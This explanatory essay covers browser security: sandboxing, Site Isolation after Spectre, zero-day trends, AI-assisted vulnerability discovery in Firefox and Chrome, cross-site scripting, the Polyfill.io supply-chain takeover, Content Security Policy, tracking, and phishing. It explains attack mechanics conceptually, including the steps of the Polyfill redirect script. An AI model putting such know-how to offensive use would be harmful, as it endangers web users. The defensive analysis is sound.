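From NCSA Mosaic in 1993 until the late 2000s, browsers generally ran as a single process, so the code that interpreted pages shared memory and permissions with the code that managed bookmarks, saved passwords and downloads. An attacker who exploited one suitable bug, such as one in the image decoder, could do everything the browser could do. In typical installations of Firefox 3 and Safari 3.1, that was everything the user could do. On Windows Vista, Internet Explorer 7 had a mode that prevented the browser from writing to the user's files, but a compromised browser could still read them and send them to the attacker.

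Apart from the bug, the attack was also cheap. In an earlier experiment, Barth, Jackson and Reis had attracted a quarter of a million visitors for about $50. They therefore designed Chromium assuming that attackers know an unpatched flaw and have persuaded the user to visit their site.

### The renderer sandbox

Google released Chrome in September 2008 with the browser in two parts. The renderer interprets pages and runs their scripts, and the browser process deals with the disk, the network and the screen. The renderer runs in a sandbox that leaves it almost no permissions of its own. To show a page, the two parts work together:

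1. The renderer asks the browser process for an address. The browser process fetches web addresses for any renderer, but refuses most renderers a `file:` address, which would name a document on the user's disk.
2. The browser process passes the page's content to the renderer without interpreting it.
3. The renderer interprets the text, decodes the images, runs the scripts and draws the result as a picture in memory.
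4. The browser process copies the picture to the window.
5. When the visitor presses a key, the operating system tells the browser process, which forwards the key press to the renderer only if the visitor is typing in the page.

The file picker follows the same design. The browser process records which files the visitor chose for which renderer, so a renderer under an attacker's control cannot upload any others. On Windows, the sandbox uses the same access lists that normally let a program do whatever its user can. Windows checks a process's security token, which identifies the user it runs for, against the list attached to each file, and Chromium starts the renderer with a token that fails nearly every check. This did not protect USB sticks in the older FAT32 format, which has no access lists, so a compromised renderer could read and change their contents.

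Google's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) describes the aim as preventing damage even after an attacker can run arbitrary code in the browser. To estimate how often this would help, Barth, Jackson and Reis took the 129 flaws patched in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari in the year to July 2008, and asked which part of Chromium would have contained each one. Fifty-four of the flaws allowed an attacker to run arbitrary code, and 38 of those would have been in the renderer, where the sandbox would have limited the damage. Another 11 would have been in the browser process, 8 of them caused by careless checking of what the browser passed to system calls. More sandboxing would not have prevented those 8, since some part of the browser has to make the calls. The exercise is hypothetical, and the researchers were judging a design they had built, but it does show how much of the danger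 was in the code that reads pages.

The design did nothing to protect one website from another after an attacker had taken over a renderer. The renderer itself enforced the same-origin policy, and the browser process let every renderer act on behalf of any website. An attacker who controlled one could therefore obtain the cookies of every site and every saved password. For example, shortly before the first release, the developers found a bug that let a malicious document load content from addresses it should not have been able to read. The browser process refused requests for files on the disk, but it fetched content from other websites and returned it.

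Barth, Jackson and Reis accepted this for compatibility. Pages may embed images, scripts and frames from anywhere, and research browsers that separated sites more strictly could not display much of the existing web.

### Spectre and a process for each site

By the late 2010s, people kept their mail, money and documents on websites, so an attacker could do serious harm without access to the disk. Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), in *Site Isolation*, describe how Chrome responded by giving each site its own renderer process. They counted 94 bugs reported in Chrome between 2014 and 2018 that let a page get around the same-origin policy and read another origin's documents. The change took them and their colleagues at Google five years and about 450,000 lines of new or altered code.

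In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack on processors. To save time, a modern processor predicts what a program will do next and does the work in advance. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data. A program can detect those traces by timing its memory reads. A script using Spectre can make the processor work ahead on data the script isn't allowed to read, then recover that data from the timing.

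Spectre attacks work without any bug in the browser. The origin check still refuses the script's request, but by then the processor may have exposed the data. Browsers had relied on software checks to keep data apart within one process, and Spectre showed that such checks were not enough. Before Site Isolation, a page on `evil.example` could put the bank's page in a frame, and both pages would usually run in the same process. The attacker's script could not access the frame's contents directly, but it might have been able to read them from the process's memory by timing memory accesses.

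Browser makers first tried to make the attack harder. They made the clocks available to scripts less precise, in some cases rounding to a millisecond, and withdrew `SharedArrayBuffer`, which lets scripts share memory but can also serve as a clock. The withdrawal disrupted web applications such as AutoCAD. Attackers could still build other clocks, or repeat a measurement until a coarse clock was enough. Browser makers also changed how they compile JavaScript, to stop the processor from working ahead on the wrong data. This slowed some programs by up to 15%, and new variants of the attack kept appearing. Reis and colleagues instead assumed that a script can read everything in its own process, and chose to keep other sites' data out of that process.

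Besides running sites in separate processes, Chrome has to keep one site's data out of another's process. Under the old design, if a page on `evil.example` used the address of the bank's account data as an image address, the image would fail to appear, but the data would still reach the page's process. Chrome's network code therefore withholds other sites' responses if they contain web pages, JSON or XML. Many servers label scripts as web pages, so the code checks the start of the content as well as the label. Relying on labels alone would have blocked 20% of responses, compared with less than 1% with the extra check.

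The browser process also records which site each renderer is for. If a renderer assigned to `evil.example` requests the bank's cookies, the browser process refuses and can shut the renderer down, because an uncompromised renderer would never make that request. Without this record, an attacker who had taken over a renderer could impersonate the bank.

According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Google turned on Site Isolation for all sites in desktop Chrome with version 67, in 2018. On Android, where phones have less memory, version 77 isolated only the sites that users log in to. Mozilla began its rollout in Firefox in 2021. The Hacker News (2021) quotes Mozilla engineer Anny Gakhokidze giving the same reason, that only the operating system's separation of processes could provide the necessary protection.

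Chrome's original version separates pages by site, and a site can include several origins. Up to 13.4% of page loads changed their origin while running through the old `document.domain` setting, and giving each origin its own process would have broken some of those pages. The webmail at `mail.example.com` and the calendar at `calendar.example.com` could therefore still share a process, separated only by the older checks. Images and scripts from other sites also remain in the page's process, because pages may embed them. Chrome leaves defense against attacks that read memory across processes to the makers of processors and operating systems.

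### What isolation costs

The main argument against the design was that more processes need more memory. Reis and colleagues measured this overhead in October 2018 by comparing equal groups of desktop Chrome users with and without Site Isolation.

| Measure | Without Site Isolation | With Site Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Renderer processes, 99th percentile | 35.0 | 52.7 |
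| Memory per renderer, median | 87.2 MB | 42.3 MB |
| Memory for the whole browser, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Memory for the whole browser, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB |
| Time until a page first shows content, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
| The same after pressing back or forward, 25th percentile | 177 ms | 227 ms |

The number of processes rose by roughly half, but total memory rose by only 9–13%, because each process had less to do and Chrome lets several tabs of one site share a process. In a laboratory test with a single tab, where no sharing was possible, one page with many frames from other sites needed 89% more memory. Pages took at most 2.25% longer to show their first content, since Chrome starts the new process while it waits for the network. Going back to a page already stored on the computer slowed more than other page loads, because it involves no such wait.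 The change let Google restore the precise clocks and `SharedArrayBuffer` and remove the changes that had slowed JavaScript.

In the six months after Site Isolation launched, Chrome received 2 reports of bugs that bypassed the same-origin policy, compared with 9 in the six months before. These numbers are small, and researchers may have moved on to other bugs once these were worth less, but Site Isolation also mitigated the 2 new ones.

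### Flaws that attackers have used

The best yearly evidence of how well the barriers hold is a count of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploited before the maker had released a fix. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Google group that investigates such attacks, lists 90 across all kinds of software in 2025, after 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Operating systems accounted for 39 of the 90 and browsers for less than 10%, so eight at most. The browser share was a historical low, well below its level in 2021 and 2022. Divided another way, 43 of the 90 were in products made for businesses, such as firewalls and server software.

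Charrier and colleagues take the decline as a sign that hardening browsers has worked, but they add that attackers have become better at hiding, so some browser attacks probably went undetected. The categories also make browsers look somewhat safer than they are. An attacker who takes over a renderer still has to escape the sandbox, and may use a flaw in the operating system to do it. In 2025, attackers did this on Android, using a compromised Chrome renderer to reach a flaw in the system's own software. The attack began in the browser, but a count by product would naturally list that flaw under operating systems. All the sandbox escapes that Google's group analysed that year depended on features of the underlying operating system or hardware, rather than on a general weakness in the browser sandbox.

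The count also doesn't measure risk per user or the number of victims. Billions of people use a handful of browsers, whereas the business category covers products from many companies, some of which had a single exploited flaw. Still, the count is consistent with the layered design forcing attackers to find several flaws where one used to be enough. Charrier and colleagues report that some attacks on phones in 2025 combined three or more flaws.

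All of these figures measure bugs in the software that enforces the same-origin rule. They leave out attacks that the rule itself allows, such as a forged request to a bank that has no defence against forgery, or a malicious script that a shop has included in its own page. A great deal of theft could therefore happen through browsers that work as designed, even when the count of exploited browser flaws is low.

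### Flaws that AI models have found

In 2026, browser makers began to find bugs much faster with the help of AI models. The first large results came from Firefox, after the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude the browser's source code. Claude found 22 vulnerabilities, and Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity. According to SC Media, Claude found the first within 20 minutes, and Mozilla fixed the vulnerabilities in Firefox 148, released on 24 February.

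Mozilla then built its own system, in which a model looks for a flaw in one part of the code and writes a test to demonstrate it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that this newer Anthropic model, available only to selected organizations, found 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In total, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

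Google had a similar experience with Chrome. Early in 2026, a system using its Gemini model found a way for a compromised renderer to make the browser process read local files, which the sandbox should prevent. The bug had been in the code for more than 13 years. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports 1,072 security fixes in Chrome 149 and 150 together, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. Google attributes the increase to AI but does not say how many of those bugs a model found first. The year's total had passed 1,800 by the end of July, according to SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*. Google's release notes (2026) list another 327 fixes in the August update to Chrome 152.

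These totals are not comparable with the zero-day count, because a zero-day is a flaw that somebody used in an attack, and nobody is known to have used most of the bugs in these totals. Mozilla rates a bug as high severity based on the kind of crash it causes. It assumes that a determined attacker could exploit the bug and does not usually build an attack to check. Mozilla also points out that one serious bug is seldom enough to take over Firefox, because an attacker who compromises a page's process is still inside the sandbox and confined to one site. Its logs showed the models repeatedly trying an escape route that human researchers had used in earlier years. Mozilla had closed that route by changing the design instead of fixing each bug, and the attempts failed.

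The age of some of the bugs suggests that browsers always had more flaws than the low number of attacks might imply. Attackers had to find the flaws and then combine them, and both took rare skill. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla had seen no bug among the 271 that an elite human researcher could not have found. If a model makes it easy for browser makers to find flaws, an equally capable model may do the same for attackers who can get access to it.

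A fix helps only once it is running on the user's machine. Chrome's source code is public, so an attacker can study a fix before most users have it. Google says fixes typically take weeks to reach the main version of Chrome, although it sends serious ones sooner, and then the user has to restart the browser. Google is testing two security updates a week and developing a way to replace a running browser's processes one at a time, without a full restart.

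According to The Next Web, Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said the defects are "finite" and that defenders can eventually find them all. That may be true of the current code, but browser makers change their code every day. Google warns that a small, unrelated edit can turn code that was safe on its own into a vulnerability, and it now uses models to check changes before they enter Chrome. In May 2026, these checks stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users.

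## What the origin does not protect against

Even a browser with no flaws left to fix would let some visits end badly, because the same-origin policy permits a good deal of harm. Whether it counts as a success depends on which of three claims one has in mind:

- A page cannot take over the device of the person who visits it.
- A page cannot read that person's data on other sites, or act there in their name.
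- The code on a site does only what that site's users would want.

The evidence for the claim about devices is strong. People open unfamiliar pages all day, yet browsers account for only a small share of the zero-days in Google's yearly count.

The claim about other sites holds well for reading their data, especially since Site Isolation, but less well for acting on them, because of request forgery. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, ranks forgery third in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), one place higher than the year before. Attackers seem to use it less than that rank suggests, since none of the forgery flaws behind the ranking appears in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

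The same-origin policy was not designed to stop a site's own code from misbehaving, which it often does. All code in an origin shares the origin's authority, so any script on a webmail page, even one that only checks spelling or counts visitors, can read every message, send mail as the user and empty the inbox. A site's security therefore depends heavily on who can get code into its pages.

### Cross-site scripting

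A mistake called cross-site scripting lets attackers get code into somebody else's page. Suppose a shop publishes customers' reviews, and an attacker writes a review that contains a script. If the shop's server copies the review into the page unchanged, every later visitor's browser treats the script as the shop's own and runs it with the shop's authority. The server can prevent this by converting the review's special characters so that browsers display the script as text.

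The attack has other forms. If a search page repeats the visitor's search term, the attacker can put the script in a link to that page and persuade people to click it. Even if the server does nothing wrong, the page's own JavaScript may take text from the address and insert it into the page as markup.

An injected script defeats all the defences against request forgery. It can read the secret token in the shop's forms because it runs in the same origin as the forms. Its requests come from the shop's own page, so the browser attaches `SameSite` cookies and reports the requests as same-origin. Marking the session cookie `HttpOnly` stops the script from copying it to the attacker, but the script can still place an order from the page the victim has open.

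Cross-site scripting ranked first in MITRE's list in both 2024 and 2025 and has been in the top two every year since 2020, according to *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026). The latest ranking draws on 39,080 reported flaws (Infosecurity Magazine, *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed*, 2025), so it is a good guide to how often developers make a mistake but a poor guide to how much damage follows. Only 7 of the cross-site scripting flaws are in the catalogue of known attacks, compared with 20 for the ninth-ranked weakness, which lets attackers run operating-system commands. These lists mostly cover software that many organizations install, so a mistake in one shop's own website rarely gets an entry, however many customers it affects.

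### Scripts that sites include on purpose

Most code from outsiders is on the page because the site's owner put it there. *Third Parties*, a chapter of the 2025 Web Almanac, a yearly survey of several million websites based on automated visits, finds that at least 90% of pages load something from another site. The median page makes 83 such requests on desktop and 79 on mobile, and among the thousand most popular sites the medians are 129 and 106. Many of these requests fetch images or fonts, which have little or no authority, but scripts are one of the largest groups.

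Included scripts often load further scripts. The median chain is three links long, and the longest in the survey had 2,285. A newspaper that adds one advertising script may therefore be giving its authority to companies it has never heard of. The survey's numbers are too low, because some trackers are disguised under a subdomain of the site that uses them and were counted as the site's own.

The browser doesn't keep track of who added each part of a page. If an included script writes a button into the page, the browser treats that button as the site's. Iqbal found that, on 1,270 real pages, 58.7% of third-party elements are recorded as belonging to the host site in browsers' standard records. This misattribution matters more once an AI agent reads the page.

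### The takeover of Polyfill.io

A polyfill is JavaScript that gives an older browser a feature it lacks. In 2014, Andrew Betts built a free service at the Financial Times that supplied polyfills to any website. A developer added one line to a page, and the server at `cdn.polyfill.io` checked which browser had sent the request and returned only the polyfills it needed. Browsers later began to update themselves, so most sites no longer needed the service, but few removed the line.

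In February 2024, a Chinese-run company called Funnull bought the domain and the project's account on GitHub, where developers publish code. Betts publicly told site owners to remove the script immediately. Cloudflare and Fastly, which deliver web content for other companies, set up safe copies of it. Most sites looked the same as before, and their pages kept running whatever the new owner's server sent.

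Sansec's *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* (2024), published on 25 June by a company that protects online shops, revealed what the server had been sending. The script redirected some people on phones to a sports betting site, and its authors had gone to some trouble to hide it. The code that Sansec published worked as follows:

1. It looked in the page for common visitor-counting services. If it found one, it waited two seconds, presumably to stay out of the statistics.
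2. It continued only on phones and tablets.
3. It selected visitors who had arrived by a link from another site, and between 10% and 20% of the others, depending on the hour.
4. It searched the page's cookies for names that suggested an administrator, and left those people alone.
5. It loaded a second script from `www.googie-anaiytics.com`, a misspelling of Google Analytics, which helped decide whether to redirect the visitor.

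The script looked for administrators by reading the cookies of whichever site had included it. It could as easily have copied those cookies or recorded what people typed, though nobody has captured a version that did. CNCF's *Polyfill.io Infrastructure Takeover Leading to Malware Distribution* records only redirection but notes that control of the domain allowed arbitrary code. cside's *Web Supply Chain Attack Explained* (2026) adds that the server could send each visitor a different script, so a version aimed at a few people might never have reached a researcher. The attacker had code on many sites but used it only to send visitors to betting sites. This suggests that taking over phones from a web page is not easy, because the same audience would otherwise have been worth far more.

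Browsers ran the script, as the rules require, and other companies stopped the attack. Google began blocking advertisements for shops that used the script, Cloudflare started replacing it with a safe copy as pages passed through its network, and the registrar, Namecheap, suspended the domain on 27 June.

Most reports gave 100,000 sites, but cside says this was only the maximum number of results that a search tool displayed, and that the full search found more than 490,000. cside sells script monitoring, so it benefits from a large number, but Censys, a company that scans the internet, still found 384,773 hosts with the script a week after Sansec's report (*July 2*, 2024). According to SecurityWeek, they included hosts linked to Hulu, Mercedes-Benz and Warner Bros, as well as government websites.

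The United States sanctioned Funnull in May 2025, mainly for providing infrastructure to fake investment sites. The U.S. Treasury's announcement, *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator*, also describes Funnull buying a code repository in 2024 and altering the code to redirect visitors. In 2026, the security firm Hudson Rock claimed that North Korean hackers were also involved. SecurityWeek's *Polyfill Supply Chain Attack Impacting 100k Sites Linked to North Korea* reports that the firm found login details for Polyfill's Cloudflare account in data stolen from a North Korean hacker's computer. This claim comes from one private company. In May 2026, 61,593 pages still contained the suspended service's address.

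Browsers have a defence against altered scripts, called subresource integrity. The developer puts a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, next to the script's address, and the browser refuses any file that doesn't match. About a quarter of pages use it for at least one file. A hash check would have stopped Funnull's script, but Willison (2024), in *25th June 2024*, explains that the service varied its output by browser, so no single hash would have matched every legitimate version.

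A site can also host its own copy of a script. This prevents anyone from changing the script by buying the domain it came from, but the copy may already be malicious when the developer downloads it. In 2025, for example, an attack called Shai-Hulud 2.0 reportedly compromised more than 1,000 packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code.

### Content Security Policy

The main defense against both problems is Content Security Policy, a header that specifies what a site's pages may load. If the shop sends `script-src 'self' https://pay.example`, the browser runs scripts from the shop's own server and from the payment company, and blocks all others. It also blocks scripts written directly into the page, such as the one in the customer's review, which the browser couldn't otherwise distinguish from the shop's own.

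It also stops the shop's own inline scripts, which many sites depend on. A developer can allow them again with the keyword `unsafe-inline`, but this also allows the attacker's script. A better method is a nonce, a random value that the server generates for each response and puts both in the header and on every script it intends to run. The attacker can't predict the value, so the injected script lacks it. Current browsers ignore `unsafe-inline` if the policy contains a nonce, so a site can keep the keyword for older browsers.

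Web Almanac's *Security* finds a Content Security Policy on 21.9% of sites in July 2025, up from 18.5% a year earlier. Helme's *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* found one on 170,057 of the 819,002 popular sites that responded, or about 21%. In 2015 the number was 1,365. But many of these policies contain no rules for scripts. The most common uses are to require encrypted connections and to control which sites may put the page in a frame.

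| Measure | Web Almanac, July 2025 | Helme, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with a policy | 21.9% | 21% |
| Policies with `unsafe-inline` | 92% of those that restrict scripts | 46.8% of all policies |
| Policies with a nonce | about 20% of those that restrict scripts | 24.7% of all policies |

The figures for `unsafe-inline` differ because Helme includes policies that never mention scripts, while the Web Almanac leaves them out. Only about a fifth of the policies that restrict scripts contain a nonce, so roughly seven in ten of them probably let any inline script run, including an attacker's. Helme's crawler visits only home pages, though. He says many customers of his company, which helps sites manage these policies, use the policies only on account and payment pages. The pages that matter most may therefore be better protected than the averages indicate.

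A stronger protection, Trusted Types, deals with pages whose own JavaScript inserts untrusted text as markup. The browser then refuses plain text in the functions that do this, so the text has to go through the site's checking code first. Helme found Trusted Types on 318 sites.

Even a perfect policy mostly decides whether a script may run, and once the script runs, it can do nearly everything the page can. A policy can also limit where the page sends data, but a malicious script may be able to send what it has found through an approved service. Sites that had a policy and used Polyfill.io had to approve Polyfill.io's address, so their policies allowed Funnull's version too.

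### Tracking and leaks between sites

Some information passes between sites without any page breaking the same-origin rule. In the simplest kind of tracking, a newspaper and a shop both include an image or script from the same advertising company. The browser sends that company's cookie with each request, usually with some indication of which site the visitor is on. The company learns that one person visited both sites, though neither site has read the other's data. The Web Almanac finds one tracking domain, `facebook.com`, on 21% of pages.

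Safari, Firefox and Brave restrict cookies of this kind, but Google dropped its plan to block them in Chrome (Web Almanac, 2025, chapter on cookies). Trackers also use fingerprinting, which identifies a browser by a combination of details such as its screen size, fonts and graphics hardware. A site can also pass its visitors' data from its own server to an advertiser's, which the browser cannot detect. No rule about origins could prevent this, because the site is sharing information that the visitor gave it.

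Browsers show visited links in a different colour, and scripts could once read that colour. A page could therefore list thousands of addresses and find out which ones the visitor had been to. Andrew Clover described this early form of history sniffing in 2002, and researchers found popular sites using it in 2010. One advertising company, Epic Marketplace, checked for visits to more than 54,000 domains until the US Federal Trade Commission intervened.

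Browser makers responded by having the relevant functions report every link as unvisited, and by limiting how pages can style visited links. In 2011, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University got around this by disguising links as parts of puzzles, so that what each of the 307 participants saw, and therefore how they solved the puzzle, depended on their browsing history. Others later found ways to tell visited links from unvisited ones by timing how long the browser took to draw them. In 2025, Chrome started marking a link as visited only if the visitor had followed it from the same site, which removes most of the information that earlier defenses tried to hide.

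Cross-site leaks can expose the contents of a user's accounts as well as their browsing history. Suppose a page on `evil.example` opens a new window at the webmail address that searches the visitor's messages for "divorce lawyer". The page cannot read the results, but browsers let it count the frames in a window it has opened. If the mail service adds a frame only when it finds a message, the count reveals whether the search found anything. The page can then try another search. On other services the clue may be how long the response takes, or whether an image loads. These leaks are closely related to Lampson's covert channels. They weaken the claim that one site cannot read another's data, though the attacker usually learns only a yes or no rather than the message itself.

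Sites can block many of these leaks with newer headers. `Cross-Origin-Opener-Policy`, for example, cuts the connection between the webmail and the window that opened it. The Web Almanac finds this header on about 2% of sites, while Helme finds it on about 12% of popular ones. A related header controls which sites may load a resource, but in about 80% of cases it is set to allow every site.

### Misreading the name

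Phishing works even if no information leaks between origins. An attacker copies a bank's login page onto a server with a similar name and sends the address to the bank's customers. The browser compares names exactly, so it treats the copy as a different origin and gives it none of the bank's cookies. But a customer has to notice the difference by reading the name. If she misses it and types in her password, the attacker can use it on the real site.

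The domain `googie-anaiytics.com`, used in the Polyfill attack, shows how hard a misleading address can be to spot. Whoever registered it probably wanted even developers, who read addresses as part of their work, to overlook it. Encryption doesn't help much, because a certificate shows that a server controls its domain name, not that the name belongs to the visitor's bank. With 97.3% of home pages now encrypted on mobile, a secure connection is very weak evidence that a site is genuine.

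Browsers used to display the verified legal name of a company that had bought a special kind of certificate. Browser makers removed the display in 2019, after Google's researchers found that people barely noticed when it was missing. Helme reports that the number of popular sites with these certificates has fallen from 15,604 in 2020 to 4,186.

Producing look-alike names can be a business, as the sanctions against Funnull show. According to the U.S. Treasury, the company generated large numbers of domain names and supplied page designs that helped criminals impersonate trusted brands. Victims in the United States reported losses of more than $200 million, over $150,000 each on average. The schemes were mostly investment frauds in which criminals first befriended the victims, so misread names explain only part of the losses.

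The most promising defence is to have the browser, rather than the user, check the site's name. A password manager offers the bank's password only on the bank's real site. A passkey, a cryptographic login stored on the user's device, goes further, because the browser won't use it on a site with the wrong name, even if the user believes the site is real. Neither helps someone who opens a new account at a fake investment company, since there is no earlier login to compare with.

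### The reply that the harm stays in one origin

Defenders of the model can answer that a malicious script harms only the site that included it, however it got there. Code without that limit can do more damage. In 2022, the maintainer of node-ipc, a package that runs outside the browser, released versions meant to overwrite files on computers in certain countries. The Polyfill script ran on far more machines, but it could not access their files, or read a visitor's bank account unless the bank had included it too. This limit protects visitors well on a newspaper's site, where there may be little to steal beyond a subscription.

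The same-origin policy limits the damage much less on a webmail site. An attacker who injects a script there can read all the messages and send new ones. The attacker can also ask the victim's other services to reset her password, read the reset links as they arrive and lock her out. The browser enforces the same-origin policy throughout, but the other services treat access to the mailbox as proof of identity, so whoever controls the webmail origin can reach accounts at many others. A service that also asks for a code from the user's phone is safer, but the service has to add that protection itself.

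Malicious code can also steal money without leaving a site's origin if customers use the site to move money. In December 2023, an attacker used a former Ledger employee's npm account to publish malicious versions of Connect Kit, a Ledger library that websites use to connect to customers' cryptocurrency wallets. These versions contained code to empty the wallets. According to cside, stored copies kept the malicious code in circulation after Ledger had published a fix. In 2026, attackers compromised a supplier of the betting market Polymarket and added similar code to Polymarket's pages, taking about $3 million by cside's account.

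The limit also applies to each site separately, so it does not restrict how many sites one attacker can reach. By altering one script, Funnull got its code running inside hundreds of thousands of origins. The boundaries between those origins did not stop the code because it did not need to cross them.

Site owners can reduce the damage by dividing a site into several origins, as airlines do when they put the card form in a payment company's frame. This brings the web closer to least privilege, but only where the parts of a site don't need the same data. A webmail service can move advertisements and attachments to other origins, but it can't easily split up the code that displays, searches and sends mail, because all of that code needs the messages.

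## Why the model worked

Browsers have run strangers' code for three decades behind a boundary with large gaps, yet people open unfamiliar pages all day and mostly come to no harm. Nobody can rerun the web's history with one ingredient removed, so the evidence about why this worked comes mainly from features and systems that lacked an ingredient and did worse. Six conditions seem to have mattered:

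1. The browser assigns authority by a mechanical rule, from the address the code came from.
2. Server names already divided what needed protecting, since each server holds its own users' data.
3. Most web programs need only their own server, and whoever holds the data consents to exceptions.
4. The browser applies the rule without interpreting what a page means, so no wording on the page can change the result.
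5. Web code began with almost no access to the device, and browser makers added powers one at a time.
6. A few browser makers can change the rules and send fixes to nearly everyone.

### An address is all the browser needs

A browser applies the same-origin rule by comparing three parts of two addresses. The comparison doesn't depend on who wrote the page or what it is for, so the rule works on pages that nobody has seen before. Developers can also predict the result. Barth advises designers of new protocols to make every important difference in trust visible in the address, because pages use addresses to specify which scripts they trust and where they send their users' passwords.

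The origin is often too large a unit, as it is for students who share one university server, and designers have repeatedly tried to make it smaller. In *Beware of Finer-Grained Origins* (2008), Jackson and Barth examined ten features that gave a privilege to only some of an origin's pages. The other pages could usually get the privilege too, because any page can put a script into another page of the same origin. Jackson and Barth call this origin contamination. The table shows four of the ten features.

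| Feature | Privilege meant for some pages only | How an attacker could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Cookies limited to one directory of a server | Reading those cookies | Put a script into any page in that directory, even a "not found" page |
| Signed archives in Firefox | Asking the user for powers such as writing to the disk | Put a script into one file of an archive that a well-known company had signed |
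| Certificates that verified a company's legal name | Showing that name beside the address | Use an ordinary certificate for the same host, then put a script into the genuine login page |
| Origins that included the server's encryption key | Reading login cookies set under that key | Wait for the genuine page to load a script, then supply a malicious one |

The proposal in the last row separated pages with different keys, so contamination alone could not defeat it. It failed because a page that includes a script gives only the script's address, which did not contain the key. An attacker who controlled the victim's name lookups could therefore answer the request for the script in the server's place if the victim clicked through certificate warnings. Jackson and Barth suggest three solutions. A browser can grant a privilege to the whole origin or not at all, put the missing information into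 the address, or refuse to load anything that lacks the required property. Google's Isolated Web Apps take the second approach by deriving an app's origin from its developer's key.

Old browsers create a further difficulty for any unit finer than the origin. MashupOS was a Microsoft Research project to redesign the browser along the lines of an operating system. In *Protection and Communication Abstractions for Web Browsers in MashupOS*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2007) considered treating each directory as a principal but rejected the idea. Site owners would still have had to keep their pages safe in existing browsers, which ignored directories, and the finer unit would then have added nothing. They recommend separate subdomains instead, but concede that people who publish on a shared server often have no control over its domain names.

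### The data already sat behind the same names

*MashupOS*, an earlier paper on the project by Howell, Jackson and colleagues, describes a page's JavaScript as "just a distributed component of the Web service" that sent it. Letting a bank's page read a customer's balance therefore gives the bank nothing new, because its server already had the balance. This also makes such broad authority inside an origin less risky than it seems. The clock on the bank's page can read far more than it needs, but only data the bank already has.

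Files on a personal computer have no such arrangement. People sort letters and tax returns by subject or year, and they expect any word processor to open any letter. The operating system therefore can't use the name of a program's maker to decide which letters the program should see. Browsers had the same problem with pages saved on the user's disk. According to Barth, some successfully granted these pages access by directory, but few others adopted the approach.

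Names match data only loosely, though, because a name identifies whoever stores the data, who may not be the person it concerns. A mailbox contains other people's messages and password-reset links for its owner's other accounts, all under the mail company's name. The same-origin model protects companies that store data from one another, but customers still have to decide whether to trust the company that stores theirs.

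### Most programs need one server

A news site, an online shop or a webmail service can get nearly everything its pages need from its own server. For years, browsers let scripts request data only from that server, and developers still built Google Maps and Outlook's webmail.

The same-origin rule worked badly for programs that combined data from several sites. In the mid-2000s, housingmaps.com placed Craigslist housing ads on Google's maps. A script on such a site, known as a mashup, could not fetch another company's data directly. Some developers had their own server collect the data and pass it on, which was slow and sent all users' traffic through one point. Others loaded the other company's code or data with a script tag, which gave that company the page's full authority. The alternative, a frame, kept the other site out of the page completely, and Wang and colleagues call this choice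 all-or-nothing trust.

Researchers proposed new page elements for cases between full access and complete isolation, including one for content that could run without any site's authority. Browsers now have rough equivalents in `postMessage`, CORS and sandboxed frames. Before those arrived, the script tag probably helped the strict rule survive by giving developers who could not work within it an unsafe way around it. The W3C still doubts, on its page about the policy, that it is a good fit for the web's needs, since the web's purpose is to link one site to another.

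### The browser doesn't weigh what a page claims

A page's origin stays the same whatever the page says, even if it claims to belong to your bank. *The Multi-Principal OS Construction of the Gazelle Web Browser* (Wang, Grier and colleagues, 2009) describes an experimental browser from Microsoft Research that took this principle furthest. In Gazelle, a small program called the Browser Kernel makes every protection decision. Each origin's pages run in their own sandboxed processes, and a frame from another origin gets a separate process. Pages can reach the network, storage or the screen only through the kernel, which also passes each click and key press to the right origin. The kernel does not interpret page content, so its logic can stay fairly simple.

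Both Microsoft projects treat the browser as an operating system in which websites take the place of users. The analogy explains the origin well, since two sites in one browser are like two people sharing a computer, and neither should be able to read the other's files. It explains the web's success less well, because the web flourished for two decades without strong enforcement of that separation. Gazelle's designers complained that no existing browser gave one component exclusive control over protection between sites, and Chrome did not put each site in its own process by default until 2018. Weaker enforcement may have been enough because there was less to steal. In slides about Gazelle, Wang and colleagues contrast the older approach, which guarded valuables on the user's machine, with their own, which assumes the valuables are online.

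A decision is much easier to influence when the browser leaves it to a person. Google's personalized home page combined small programs, called gadgets, from many authors. Gadgets in separate frames could not work together, so Google also let users add gadgets that ran as part of the page itself. It warned them that this could expose their Google cookies and told them to "Click OK if you trust this module's author." Howell and colleagues describe a similar dialog for AOL's chat window. A gadget's author cannot change how a browser compares two addresses, but may well get someone to click OK by giving the gadget an appealing name and description.

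Simple logic does miss some attacks. A page that cannot make the browser break the rule can still make it send a forged request, which the rule allows.

### Powers arrived one at a time

The first scripts could change a page and respond to clicks, but they had no access to the camera, the visitor's location or the USB ports. Each of these came later as a separate feature, so browser makers could debate each one and sometimes reject it, as Mozilla and Apple did with WebUSB.

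Starting with few powers matters because powers are much harder to withdraw than to add. In 2009, Gazelle's designers refused to support `document.domain`, the 1996 setting that relaxes a page's origin, because a page that uses it cannot control which other subdomains gain access to the page. The setting's removal is still unfinished, and WHATWG says the process "takes many years". Flash Player, a browser plug-in, also had to tighten its rules. Wang and colleagues report that it treated neighbouring subdomains as one origin until version 7, and that until version 9 its default settings let Flash content interact freely with pages from other origins.

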